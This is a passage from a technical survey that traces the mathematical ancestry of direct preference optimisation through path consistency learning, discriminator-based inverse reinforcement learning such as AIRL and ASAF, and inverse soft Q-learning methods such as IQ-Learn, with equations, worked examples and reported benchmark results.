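The left-hand side is the quantity inside the sigmoid in DPO's loss. The converse still holds after the subtraction. If a policy satisfies this equation for every pair of responses to a prompt, then its log-ratios all equal $r/\beta$ minus the same constant. Because its probabilities sum to one, that constant must be $\log Z(x)$, so the policy is optimal.

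This subtraction was of little use to the 2017 algorithms. They could learn from any part of a path, and in the middle of a game there is often no second path from the same state. A learned value function also let them combine evidence from different states. In language-model training, by contrast, it is easy to get several responses to the same prompt, and preference data already come as pairs of such responses.

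### Path consistency in language models

*Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* applied unified PCL to text generation in 2021, two years before DPO. It trained a text generator with a loss built from the generator's log-probabilities, and the training text could come from the current model, other models, or a noisy collection of existing text. Unlike DPO, it needed a reward function to score the text.

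*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) rederives the one-step PCL loss from importance sampling. The paper studies ways to steer text generation by estimating how promising each partial text is.

*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) applies path consistency to complete responses, so that $\beta$ times the sum of the token log-ratios equals the reward minus the prompt's value. It also explains that the soft Bellman equation relates the value of a partial response to the values of all possible next tokens, whereas path consistency involves only the tokens in the response.

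Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, reached a similar loss from an older idea, which is to reduce the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation directly. They treat a language model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities, as soft Q-values divided by $\beta$. The reference policy goes into the reward, as in section 1. Adding up the token-level differences over a response and squaring the total gives, apart from a constant factor,

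$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + V_\theta(x) - r(x,y)\right)^2.$$

In TBRM, $V_\theta(x)$ is $\beta$ times the log-sum-exp of the first token's logits. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, so ordinary training leaves that constant undetermined. TBRM uses it to store the prompt's soft value.

TBRM needs one response per prompt and no separate value network. Yuan and colleagues tested it on six sets of mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. It scored 1.3 percentage points higher on average than GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several responses to each prompt. It also outperformed PPO while using 22.5% less training time and 33% less GPU memory. Its best score on the AIME 2024 competition problems was 30.5%, with a 7-billion-parameter model. Yuan and colleagues proved that TBRM approaches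 the best KL-regularised policy even when trained on data from other policies, under standard assumptions about what the model can represent. The improvement over GRPO is modest, so the lower computing requirements may matter more in practice.

*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) still uses this loss, and credits its trajectory-level form with avoiding the double-sampling problem. That problem arises when the next state is random, because squaring the error for one sampled outcome also penalises the variation between outcomes. But transitions in text are deterministic, so a token-level loss would avoid the problem too. Summing over the whole response has the clearer advantage of not requiring a reward for each token.

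Moonshot AI also trained Kimi k1.5 (2025) with a squared loss based on the closed-form optimum. The reference policy is the model at the start of each training round, and the mean reward of several sampled responses replaces $V(x)$. This is a good approximation when $\beta$ is large compared with the differences in reward. In the three-response example, the mean reward under the reference policy is 0.9, while the soft value is 0.925 at $\beta = 10$ and 1.143 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 1$, using the mean would change the error for response A from −0.143 to 0.1, so an update on A alone would make A more likely instead of less likely. The effect of this approximation on the updates averages out if the responses come from the current policy, but not if they come from older data.

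*REBEL* (2024) avoids the approximation by using two responses to the same prompt. In round $k$, it fits the difference between their log-ratios to the difference between their rewards:

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_k(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_k(y_2\mid x)} - \big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2.$$

The policy from one round, $\pi_k$, is the reference for the next. In tests on text and image generation, REBEL matched and sometimes beat much more complex methods. Using a preference model in place of the reward was left as an open question.

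| Method | What it fits | How it handles the prompt's soft value | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path consistency learning, 2017 | Log-probabilities along any stretch of a path | Learns it | Observed rewards |
| TBRM, 2025 | Log-ratio of a whole response | Calculates it from the first token's logits | Correctness of the answer |
| Kimi k1.5, 2025 | Log-ratio of a whole response | Replaces it with the mean reward | Reward for each response |
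| *REBEL*, 2024 | Difference between two log-ratios | Cancels it | Difference between two rewards |
| DPO, 2023 | Difference between two log-ratios | Cancels it | A person's choice |

### Observed and inferred rewards

Schulman and colleagues came closest to DPO's central idea, because they replaced the estimated reward in a loss with a log-ratio plus a constant. Unified PCL used a single network as both policy and value function, much as a DPO-trained language model serves as both policy and reward model.

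However, all these methods use an observed reward, such as a game's score or a program's check of an answer, and look for the policy that matches it. The path relation contains a reward, a policy and a value function. If the reward is known, only one policy and one value function satisfy the relation everywhere. But if the reward is unknown, every policy with nonzero probabilities satisfies it, because we can choose any $V$ and define the reward to make the two sides equal. Choosing between policies then requires other information, which inverse soft Q-learning later got from demonstrations and DPO gets from comparisons.

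The type of data also affects where training stops. If two responses have rewards that differ by 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, REBEL's loss is smallest when their log-ratios differ by 10. For a single recorded choice between the same two responses, DPO's loss keeps falling as the chosen response's log-ratio rises relative to the other's.

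## 2014 to 2020: discriminators built from policy log-probabilities

When the reward is unknown, the path relation from section 5 fits any policy, so choosing between policies requires other evidence. Between 2014 and 2020, several groups obtained it by training a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from other behaviour. They built the classifier from log-probabilities and values, and the last of their methods has a loss very similar to DPO's.

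### What a classifier learns about two distributions

A discriminator is a classifier that receives samples from two sources, here an expert with distribution $p_E$ and a learner with distribution $p_L$. Its output $D(x)$ is the estimated probability that sample $x$ came from the expert. With equal numbers of samples from each source, training maximises the average of $\log D$ on the expert's samples plus the average of $\log(1-D)$ on the learner's. A single $x$ contributes $p_E(x)\log D(x) + p_L(x)\log(1-D(x))$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

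$$D^\ast(x) = \frac{p_E(x)}{p_E(x)+p_L(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^\ast(x)}{1-D^\ast(x)} = \log\frac{p_E(x)}{p_L(x)}.$$

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues derived the optimal discriminator for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network learns to produce samples that the discriminator can't separate from real data. The log-odds of the optimal discriminator are the log-ratio of the real data's density to the generator's. Training a discriminator therefore estimates this ratio from samples alone, without a formula for either density.

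If the expert in the three-response example from section 1 is the optimal policy and the learner is the reference policy, the best discriminator gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.464, 0.242 and 0.702 of coming from the expert. The log-odds are −0.143, −1.143 and 0.857, which are the log-ratios in the earlier table and, at $\beta = 1$, DPO's implicit rewards. A classifier could therefore recover the implicit reward without comparisons if someone could supply demonstrations from the optimal policy.

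### Logistic regression on value differences

Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya used this property for inverse reinforcement learning in 2014. They started from Todorov's linearly solvable problems, in which the log-ratio identity links an expert's moves to those of a baseline $b$. With $\beta = 1$ and a discount factor,

$$\log\frac{\pi_E(s'\mid s)}{b(s'\mid s)} = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Their first method assumed a linear reward function. *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression* (2016) and Uchibe's *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression* (2017) extended it to nonlinear rewards.

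A classifier that sees a state and the next state also picks up differences in how often the expert and the baseline visit the first state. In the version that Uchibe and Doya (2020), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, later set out, a first classifier looks at states alone and estimates $\log(p_E(s)/p_b(s))$. A second one looks at whole moves, and its log-odds have the form

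$$\log\frac{D(s,s')}{1-D(s,s')} = \log\frac{p_E(s)}{p_b(s)} + r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

The first term stays fixed while logistic regression fits $r$ and $V$.

Dvijotham and Todorov's OptV required the passive dynamics because it summed over all possible next states to normalise the expert's probabilities. Logistic regression requires only a record of baseline moves. The model learns $V(s)$ as a free output instead of computing it as a log-sum-exp, and training to reduce classification errors pushes it towards the right level. The fixed baseline is a weakness when the expert and the baseline rarely make the same moves, because a classifier can then separate them almost perfectly, and very different log-odds fit the data about equally well.

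### A reward inside the discriminator

A baseline that learns to resemble the expert avoids that weakness. Chelsea Finn and colleagues described such a method in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016). Their discriminator judges complete trajectories and uses the learner's own probability $q(\tau)$ of producing each one:

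$$D(\tau) = \frac{\exp(r(\tau))}{\exp(r(\tau)) + q(\tau)}.$$

This has the same form as the optimal discriminator, but replaces the expert's density with $\exp(r)$, as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning does. The learned $r$ absorbs the constant $-\log Z$. Training the discriminator updates the reward, and the learner's samples replace the sum over all trajectories that made the 2008 method computationally demanding.

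The learner then trains on the discriminator's log-odds, which equal $r(\tau) - \log q(\tau)$. Their average over the learner's trajectories is the expected reward plus the entropy of those trajectories, so the learner is doing ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Finn and colleagues concluded that a sample-based form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is mathematically equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator is given the generator's density.

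Building $q$ into the discriminator also preserves the reward at the end of training. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), published in the same year, uses an unrestricted discriminator. Once the learner matches the expert, that discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and contains no information about what the expert was trying to do. With $q$ built in, an output of 0.5 means $\exp(r) = q$. If the expert follows a trajectory 60% of the time and the learner follows it 30% of the time, the best $r$ is $\log 0.6$ and the output is 0.667. When the learner also reaches 60%, the output falls to 0.5, but $r$ is still $\log 0.6$.

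The 2016 paper was theoretical. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) implemented the trajectory version in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but it worked only on the simplest of four tasks, balancing a pendulum. On a simulated four-legged "ant", it scored 460.6, against 1,358.7 for GAIL. A discriminator trained on whole trajectories overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor learning signal.

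### Separating the reward from the value

Fu and colleagues therefore judged single steps, replacing $q(\tau)$ with the policy's probability of one action:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp(f(s,a))}{\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

When the policy matches the expert, $f(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, which at $\beta = 1$ equals the soft advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Like the reward $\log p(a\mid x)$ in section 2, it explains behaviour in the original environment but can be misleading in a new one, where an agent that optimises it tends to copy the expert's old actions.

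Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), splits $f$ into a reward $g$ and a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

In a deterministic environment whose true reward depends only on the state, the best $g$ equals the true reward and the best $h$ equals the soft value function, each up to a constant. The formula for $f$ is then the log-ratio identity without a reference policy. With random transitions, $f$ is a one-sample estimate of the advantage.

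As with OptV in section 3, restricting the reward to states rules out most shaping. A shaping term is possible only if its potential is the same for all the states that can follow a given state. If chains of shared predecessors link all the states, the potential is the same everywhere and the expert's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. Text doesn't meet this condition, so shaping remains possible there (see section 3). Fu and colleagues also proved that when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward can stay correct under all possible dynamics only if it also depends only on the state.

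The first experiment used random environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state earned a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward, while a version whose reward could also depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage. Under new transition probabilities, the state-only reward still led to the best policy, but the shaped advantage led to one only marginally better than random.

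Two harder tests changed the simulation after the reward had been learned. In the first, the experimenters moved a wall in a maze to block the demonstrated route, and no method except state-only AIRL consistently found the goal. In the second, they shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs, so it needed a new way of walking.

| Method | Score with the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| Policy from GAIL, transferred directly | −58.8 |
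| Trajectory discriminator, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL, the ant turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, while with the alternatives it did not move forwards. But AIRL's score was 41% of the score reached with the true reward, so the learned reward transferred only partly.

When the environment stayed the same, AIRL with an unrestricted reward performed about as well as GAIL. Restricting the reward to states lowered the score on one task, a running "half-cheetah", from 1,839.8 to 891.9. The state-only form therefore risks worse performance if the true reward does not depend on state alone, and it helps mainly when the environment changes.

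Uchibe and Doya later combined the two approaches. Their entropy-regularised imitation learning assumes that the expert's objective includes both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards the learner's latest policy. The discriminator reduces to that of the earlier logistic-regression method if only the KL penalty is kept, and to AIRL's if only the entropy bonus is kept and the separate state classifier is removed. On six simulated control tasks, the combined method needed less interaction with the environment than five alternatives. The state classifier was vital when a robot arm started from different positions than the expert's. Language models trained on complete responses don't need this classifier, since the expert and the learner answer the same prompts.

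### A discriminator that is already the next policy

AIRL still alternates between two kinds of training. The factor $\exp(f)$ can be any positive number, so it isn't a policy, and a reinforcement learning algorithm has to find one that matches it. Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, removed this stage by putting a trainable policy where $\exp(f)$ had been. Let $\pi(\tau)$ be the product of a policy's action probabilities along a trajectory. Their discriminator is

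$$D(\tau) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau)+\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)} = \sigma\big(\log\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) - \log\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\big).$$

The environment's transition probabilities appear in all three terms of the fraction and cancel. The old policy is frozen, and only the new one is trainable. Since the best discriminator has the expert's distribution in the numerator, training the discriminator to its optimum makes $\pi_{\text{new}}$ reproduce the expert's trajectories without a separate reinforcement learning step.

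In each iteration, adversarial soft advantage fitting (ASAF) generates trajectories with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, trains the discriminator for a few passes over these and the expert's trajectories, and copies $\pi_{\text{new}}$ into $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The method is named for the soft advantage because a maximum-entropy policy's log-probability is its soft advantage divided by $\beta$. For discrete actions, the network's raw scores act as $Q/\beta$, as the logits do in TBRM.

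Each update raises the log-probability of expert trajectories with weight $1-D$ and lowers that of the learner's trajectories with weight $D$. At the start of each round, the policy being trained is equal to the policy that generated the learner's trajectories, so both weights are one half. The terms from the learner's trajectories then average to zero, because those trajectories are sampled from the same policy whose log-probabilities are being lowered. This makes the first update, on average, half the update from plain imitation. The learner's samples matter only later in the round, when they indicate which behaviour has become too likely.

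Barde and colleagues compared ASAF with GAIL, AIRL and soft Q imitation learning, which gives a reward of one for the expert's steps and zero for the learner's. With ten demonstrations on simple control tasks, ASAF quickly reached the expert's performance and stayed there, while the other methods' performance occasionally dropped. This stability is useful in imitation learning because developers usually have no reward to help them decide when to stop training.

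Full-trajectory ASAF learned poorly on longer simulated locomotion tasks with 25 demonstrations. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and each update needed several of them. Variants that treated short windows or single steps as complete trajectories did well. The single-step variant assumes that the expert and the learner visit the same states equally often, which is false until the learner has matched the expert, but it still worked on all the locomotion tasks.

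The last test was Pommerman, a bomb-laying game, against a randomly moving opponent. All the ASAF variants beat the three adversarial and reinforcement learning baselines, but so did plain imitation. This result supports dropping the reinforcement learning stage but gives less reason to prefer a discriminator to plain imitation. Across all the tests, ASAF matched or beat earlier methods in all but one environment.

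### ASAF's loss beside DPO's

Write $h(\tau) = \log\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau)/\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\big)$. The ASAF loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASAF}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{expert}}\big[\log\sigma(h(\tau))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\log\sigma(-h(\tau))\big],$$

while DPO minimises $-\,\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)]$, with $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

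| | ASAF, 2020 | DPO, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a sample | Log-ratio of trainable to frozen policy | The same log-ratio, times $\beta$ |
| Loss | Logistic, for each sample separately | Logistic, for the difference between two samples |
| Samples whose scores rise | Expert demonstrations | Responses that people chose |
| Samples whose scores fall | The learner's own latest trajectories | Responses that people rejected |
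| Frozen policy | Replaced after every round | Stays the same |
| Normalising term | None, because the target is already a distribution | Cancels within each pair |
| Separate reinforcement learning stage | None | None |
| Best policy | The expert's | Reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$ |

By 2020, researchers had therefore published a way to train a policy through the log-ratio in a logistic loss, along with the argument that it makes policy optimisation unnecessary. Of all the constructions so far, ASAF comes closest to step 4 of DPO's derivation. However, ASAF's frozen policy only supplies contrasting samples, and the best policy is the expert's whichever frozen policy one uses, whereas changing the reference policy in DPO changes the optimum.

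ASAF also needs no reward. It treats a trajectory as good because an expert produced it, so it can't learn that one demonstration is better than another, and in theory the best it can do is match the expert. Julien Roy, who worked on ASAF, discusses this limitation in his thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). He notes that demonstrations can be expensive and require great skill, and that judging a solution is often easier than producing one. The preference-based method he describes is a form of the two-stage procedure from section 1.

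### From demonstrations to language models

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) applies DPO's loss to the kind of data ASAF uses. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) takes prompts and responses from an ordinary fine-tuning dataset and has the current model write its own response to each prompt. The dataset's response is treated as chosen and the model's as rejected, so no person has to compare them. The current model is also the reference policy, and the trained model replaces it in the next round.

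As in ASAF, the part of the update that makes the model's own responses less likely averages to zero at the start of a round, so the first update points in the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning. Once the model's responses have the same distribution as the dataset's, the average update is zero. SPIN can therefore move a model's responses toward the dataset's distribution, but not beyond it.

The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on 200,000 conversations. The first round of SPIN used 50,000 model-written responses and gave results comparable to DPO with 62,000 new preference examples. After the second round, SPIN scored higher than DPO on most of the benchmarks. These benchmarks mainly test knowledge and reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that people would prefer SPIN's answers.

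Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, went further and argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback is itself a form of imitation, with the chosen responses as demonstrations. They fit the policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r)/Z$ to the chosen responses by maximum likelihood, which gives the loss

$$-r(x,y_w) + \log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)).$$

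They then replace the reference policy in the sum with one that gives probability one half to each response in the pair. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss.

That replacement is too crude to make the two goals the same. In the three-response example, suppose people compare pairs drawn from the reference policy and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

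| Response | Reference policy | Among chosen responses | Among rejected responses | KL-regularised optimum at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.523 | 0.477 | 0.433 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.185 | 0.415 | 0.096 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.292 | 0.108 | 0.471 |

Imitating the chosen responses would give C, the best response, a probability of 0.292 instead of 0.471. A response only has to beat one alternative to be chosen, so many of the chosen responses are mediocre.

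The second part of the argument takes imitation as the goal and asks how to achieve it. Xiao and colleagues want the policy to match the distribution of chosen responses, $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$. The target log-ratio is then $\log(\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Its normalising sum is exactly one, so nothing needs to cancel and any method for estimating density ratios will do. They call the resulting family direct imitation learning (DIL). With $f = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, three of its losses are:

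| Loss | Term for a chosen response | Term for a rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | $-e^{f}$ | $\tfrac12 e^{2f}$ |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-f})$ | $\log(1+e^{f})$ |
| Unbounded KL | $-f$ | $e^{f}$ |

The logistic version is ASAF's loss with a fixed reference policy and with rejected responses in place of the learner's own. All three treat rejected responses as if they were samples from the reference policy. In the example they aren't, since C makes up 20% of the reference policy's responses but only 11% of the rejected ones.

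DPO arises from a fourth way of estimating the ratio, in which a classifier sees one response from each distribution and has to identify the one from $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$. This contrastive method leaves an unknown factor for each prompt, which cancels within the pair. However, if the two responses really came from those distributions, DPO's best policy would be proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

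This equals $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ only at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it raises the ratio to the tenth power, so the policy exaggerates the difference between the chosen responses and the reference policy instead of imitating the chosen responses.

The losses did well in tests, whatever the status of the theory. GPT-4 rated the least-squares version's summaries of Reddit posts above the dataset's chosen summaries 60% of the time, against 58% for DPO's. In dialogue, the figures were 65% and 59%. The logistic version scored higher than DPO on all four reasoning benchmarks reported for it, with both Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. The margins ranged from 0.27 to 11.37 percentage points. The largest were on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which DPO had made both models worse than before preference training.

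## 2019 to 2023: inverse soft Q-learning

Adversarial soft advantage fitting, the 2020 method with a loss close to DPO's, trained a policy from demonstrations without learning a reward. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups obtained a reward and a policy from one function, by solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)\big).$$

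This version gives the entropy bonus a weight of one and has no reference policy. For any choice of Q-values, the first formula gives the reward for which they are correct, and $\exp(Q-V)$ gives the best policy for that reward. In the engine example from section 2, the two Q-values for each kind of engine determine how often the superintendent replaces it and the rewards for keeping and replacing it.

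Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning had to solve a planning problem for every reward it tried. Searching over Q-functions avoids this because each Q-function is already the solution to the planning problem for the reward it implies.

### Imitation without a reward model

Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine introduced a simpler method, soft Q imitation learning, in *SQIL* (2019). It makes three changes to ordinary soft Q-learning. The replay memory starts out filled with the expert's steps, each with a reward of 1. The agent's own steps go into the same memory with a reward of 0. Each training batch contains equal numbers of both. The agent can therefore earn reward only by acting as the expert did or by returning to situations the expert encountered.

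Once the agent succeeds at imitating the expert, the same action in the same state appears in the memory with a reward of 1 when it comes from the expert and 0 when it comes from the agent. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) points out that the solution keeps shifting with the samples drawn, which can make training unstable near the end.

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, wanted to avoid collecting new experience for every update. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy visits, with later steps discounted, and $\rho_E$ the expert's. The KL divergence between them can be written as

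$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_E) = \max_r\Big\{-\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r] - \log\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[e^{-r}\big]\Big\}.$$

The first average requires samples from the current policy. Their method, ValueDICE, replaces $r(s,a)$ with $Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$, where the policy chooses $a'$. The intermediate terms cancel along each path, as in section 5, leaving only $(1-\gamma)$ times the average Q-value at the start. The method can therefore train the policy on stored data, without an explicit reward or a separate reinforcement learning stage.

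ValueDICE still trains the Q-function and the policy against each other. Its objective also contains the logarithm of an average, which is hard to estimate from small batches. If $e^{-r}$ equals 1 for half the data and 3 for the other half, the correct value is $\log 2 = 0.693$, but estimates from single samples average 0.549. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) identified this bias and two other problems: ValueDICE mixes in other stored data when demonstrations are scarce, which changes the problem it solves, and its substitution for $r$ relies on an assumption that rarely holds during training. The paper's entropy-regularised version recovered the expert's policy from one demonstration without further data.

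### IQ-Learn's single objective

Garg and colleagues started from the standard inverse reinforcement learning problem, which looks for a reward that makes the expert do well compared with every other policy:

$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r] - H(\pi) - \psi(r).$$

$H$ is the policy's entropy and $\psi$ is a penalty that keeps the reward from growing without limit. To replace $r$ with $Q$, they defined the inverse soft Bellman operator for a fixed policy $\pi$:

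$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

This operator is a bijection, so each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function and vice versa. To prove it, let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next. The operator becomes $r = Q - \gamma P^\pi(Q-\log\pi)$, which rearranges to

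$$Q = \log\pi + (I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}(r-\log\pi).$$

The inverse exists because the series $I + \gamma P^\pi + \gamma^2(P^\pi)^2 + \dots$ converges when $\gamma$ is below one. A given reward and policy therefore determine a single discounted sum over future steps.

For a given $Q$, the best policy in the inner problem is the softmax $\exp(Q-V)$. Substituting it removes the minimisation and leaves one objective, which IQ-Learn maximises over $Q$:

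$$\mathcal{J}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\phi(r_Q(s,a))\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

Here $r_Q$ is the reward from the formula at the start of the section, and $\phi$ combines the reward with its penalty. The first term measures how much reward the expert's behaviour earns. The second is the most that any policy could earn, including its entropy bonus. Maximising the difference therefore means searching for a reward under which the expert is close to optimal.

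Garg and colleagues mostly used $\phi(r) = r - r^2/(4\alpha)$, which penalises large rewards and corresponds to the chi-squared divergence between $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$. At the optimum,

$$r(s,a) = 2\alpha\left(1-\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}\right).$$

If the learner matched the expert exactly, every reward would be zero, but zero rewards would make the learner choose uniformly at random, so it cannot match the expert exactly. The commuter from section 2 takes the bus 80% of the time. Without the penalty, the fitted policy does the same, and the bus is worth 1.386 more than the car. At $\alpha = 1$, the fitted policy takes the bus 72.3% of the time, with rewards of 0.192 for the bus and −0.768 for the car. At $\alpha = 10$, it takes the bus 78.9% of the time.

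IQ-Learn can estimate the starting-value term from any set of moves, because the average of $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ over a policy's discounted visits always equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the average starting value. If the moves come from the expert alone, the loss becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)\big] + \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[r_Q(s,a)^2\big].$$

The offline objective of inverse soft Q-learning is behavioral cloning plus a penalty on squared rewards. Only the penalty includes the next state, so only it uses information about an action's consequences. In the online version, half the transitions come from the learner's own experience, which adds information about states missing from the demonstrations.

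Garg and colleagues tested imitation methods in a three-state environment where the expert's first action leads, half the time, to a state that the one demonstration never entered. Plain imitation scored 54 out of 100 because it hadn't learned what to do in that state. Soft Q imitation learning and online IQ-Learn both learned to return to the familiar state and scored 100.

### Performance and recovered rewards

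On simulated robots, IQ-Learn came close to the expert's score or slightly exceeded it after seeing one demonstration.

| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,252.5 | 3,312.1 | 3,546.4 | 3,532.7 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,080.0 | 3,835.6 | 5,076.6 | 5,098.3 |
| Walker | 4,013.7 | 3,842.6 | 5,134.0 | 5,274.5 |
| Ant | 2,299.1 | 1,806.3 | 4,362.9 | 4,700.0 |
| Humanoid | 232.6 | 644.5 | 5,227.1 | 5,312.8 |

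Garg and colleagues used 20 demonstrations for Atari games. IQ-Learn scored 19 at Pong against the expert's 21, and 320 at Breakout against 376. On a scale from random play to the expert's level, its scores were three to seven times those of soft Q imitation learning. GAIL and ValueDICE still played almost at random after a million steps.

Garg and colleagues also compared the recovered rewards with the true ones. The correlation was 0.99 for the hopper, 0.86 for the half-cheetah and 0.67 for Pong. On the hopper, GAIL's rewards reached 0.90 and those of soft Q imitation learning 0.72. But the hopper comparison used total rewards for whole episodes. Reward shaping mostly cancels over an episode, so a high correlation between totals is weak evidence that the reward for each step is correct.

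The IQ-Learn paper acknowledges that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and may not transfer to another environment. It also credits earlier work that used a similar inverse operator, including Dvijotham and Todorov's 2010 paper, which recovered costs from a fitted value function. IQ-Learn extended that idea to neural networks and unknown dynamics.

### What demonstrations still leave open

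Kang's 2026 lecture note shows that only IQ-Learn's penalty determines which reward is selected from those consistent with the same behaviour. Adding an arbitrary number $c(s)$ to every Q-value in state $s$ changes the reward only by the shaping term $c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$, so the policy stays the same. This term averages $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[c(s_0)]$ over the expert's visits, and an opposite change in the starting-value term cancels it.

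For a bus that starts with a new engine, the three rewards in section 2's engine table have average squares of 5.46 if replacing earns nothing, 0.20 if keeping earns nothing, and 0.50 if the reward is $\log p(a\mid x)$. The penalty therefore favours the second reward. It would do so even if the first were true, although the two predict very different behaviour in a bus's last month. Kang calls this a preference of the penalty, not a statistical identification of the true reward. An anchor action with a known reward would identify the true reward, but IQ-Learn doesn't require one.

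### Reading the reward directly from the policy

A year before IQ-Learn, Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had derived a reward directly from the expert's action probabilities. They replaced the entropy bonus with a general penalty $\Omega$, a strongly convex function of the policy's action probabilities. One reward that makes the expert's policy $\pi$ optimal is

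$$t(s,a) = \Omega'(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\Omega'(s,a')\big] + \Omega(\pi(\cdot\mid s)),$$

where $\Omega'(s,a)$ is the derivative of the penalty with respect to the probability of action $a$. With this reward, the learner's problem becomes minimising a measure of distance from the expert's policy, so copying the expert is the only solution. Shaping this reward with any potential gives further solutions.

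For the ordinary entropy bonus, $\Omega = \sum_a\pi\log\pi$ and the formula reduces to $t = \log\pi(a\mid s)$, the reward in the last row of the engine table. Jeon and colleagues didn't use a KL penalty towards a reference policy, but the same calculation applies to it. If $\Omega = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, then

$$t(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)},$$

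which for a complete response is DPO's implicit reward.

The inferred rewards also depend heavily on the assumed penalty. Jeon and colleagues were especially interested in Tsallis entropy, an alternative measure of randomness. In one common version, the difference between two actions' rewards is the difference between their probabilities. The same observed choices would then make the commuter's bus worth 0.6 more than the car, instead of 1.386. To learn such rewards from samples, Jeon and colleagues extended adversarial inverse reinforcement learning by replacing $\log\pi$ in the discriminator with $t(s,a)$ for the learner's policy.

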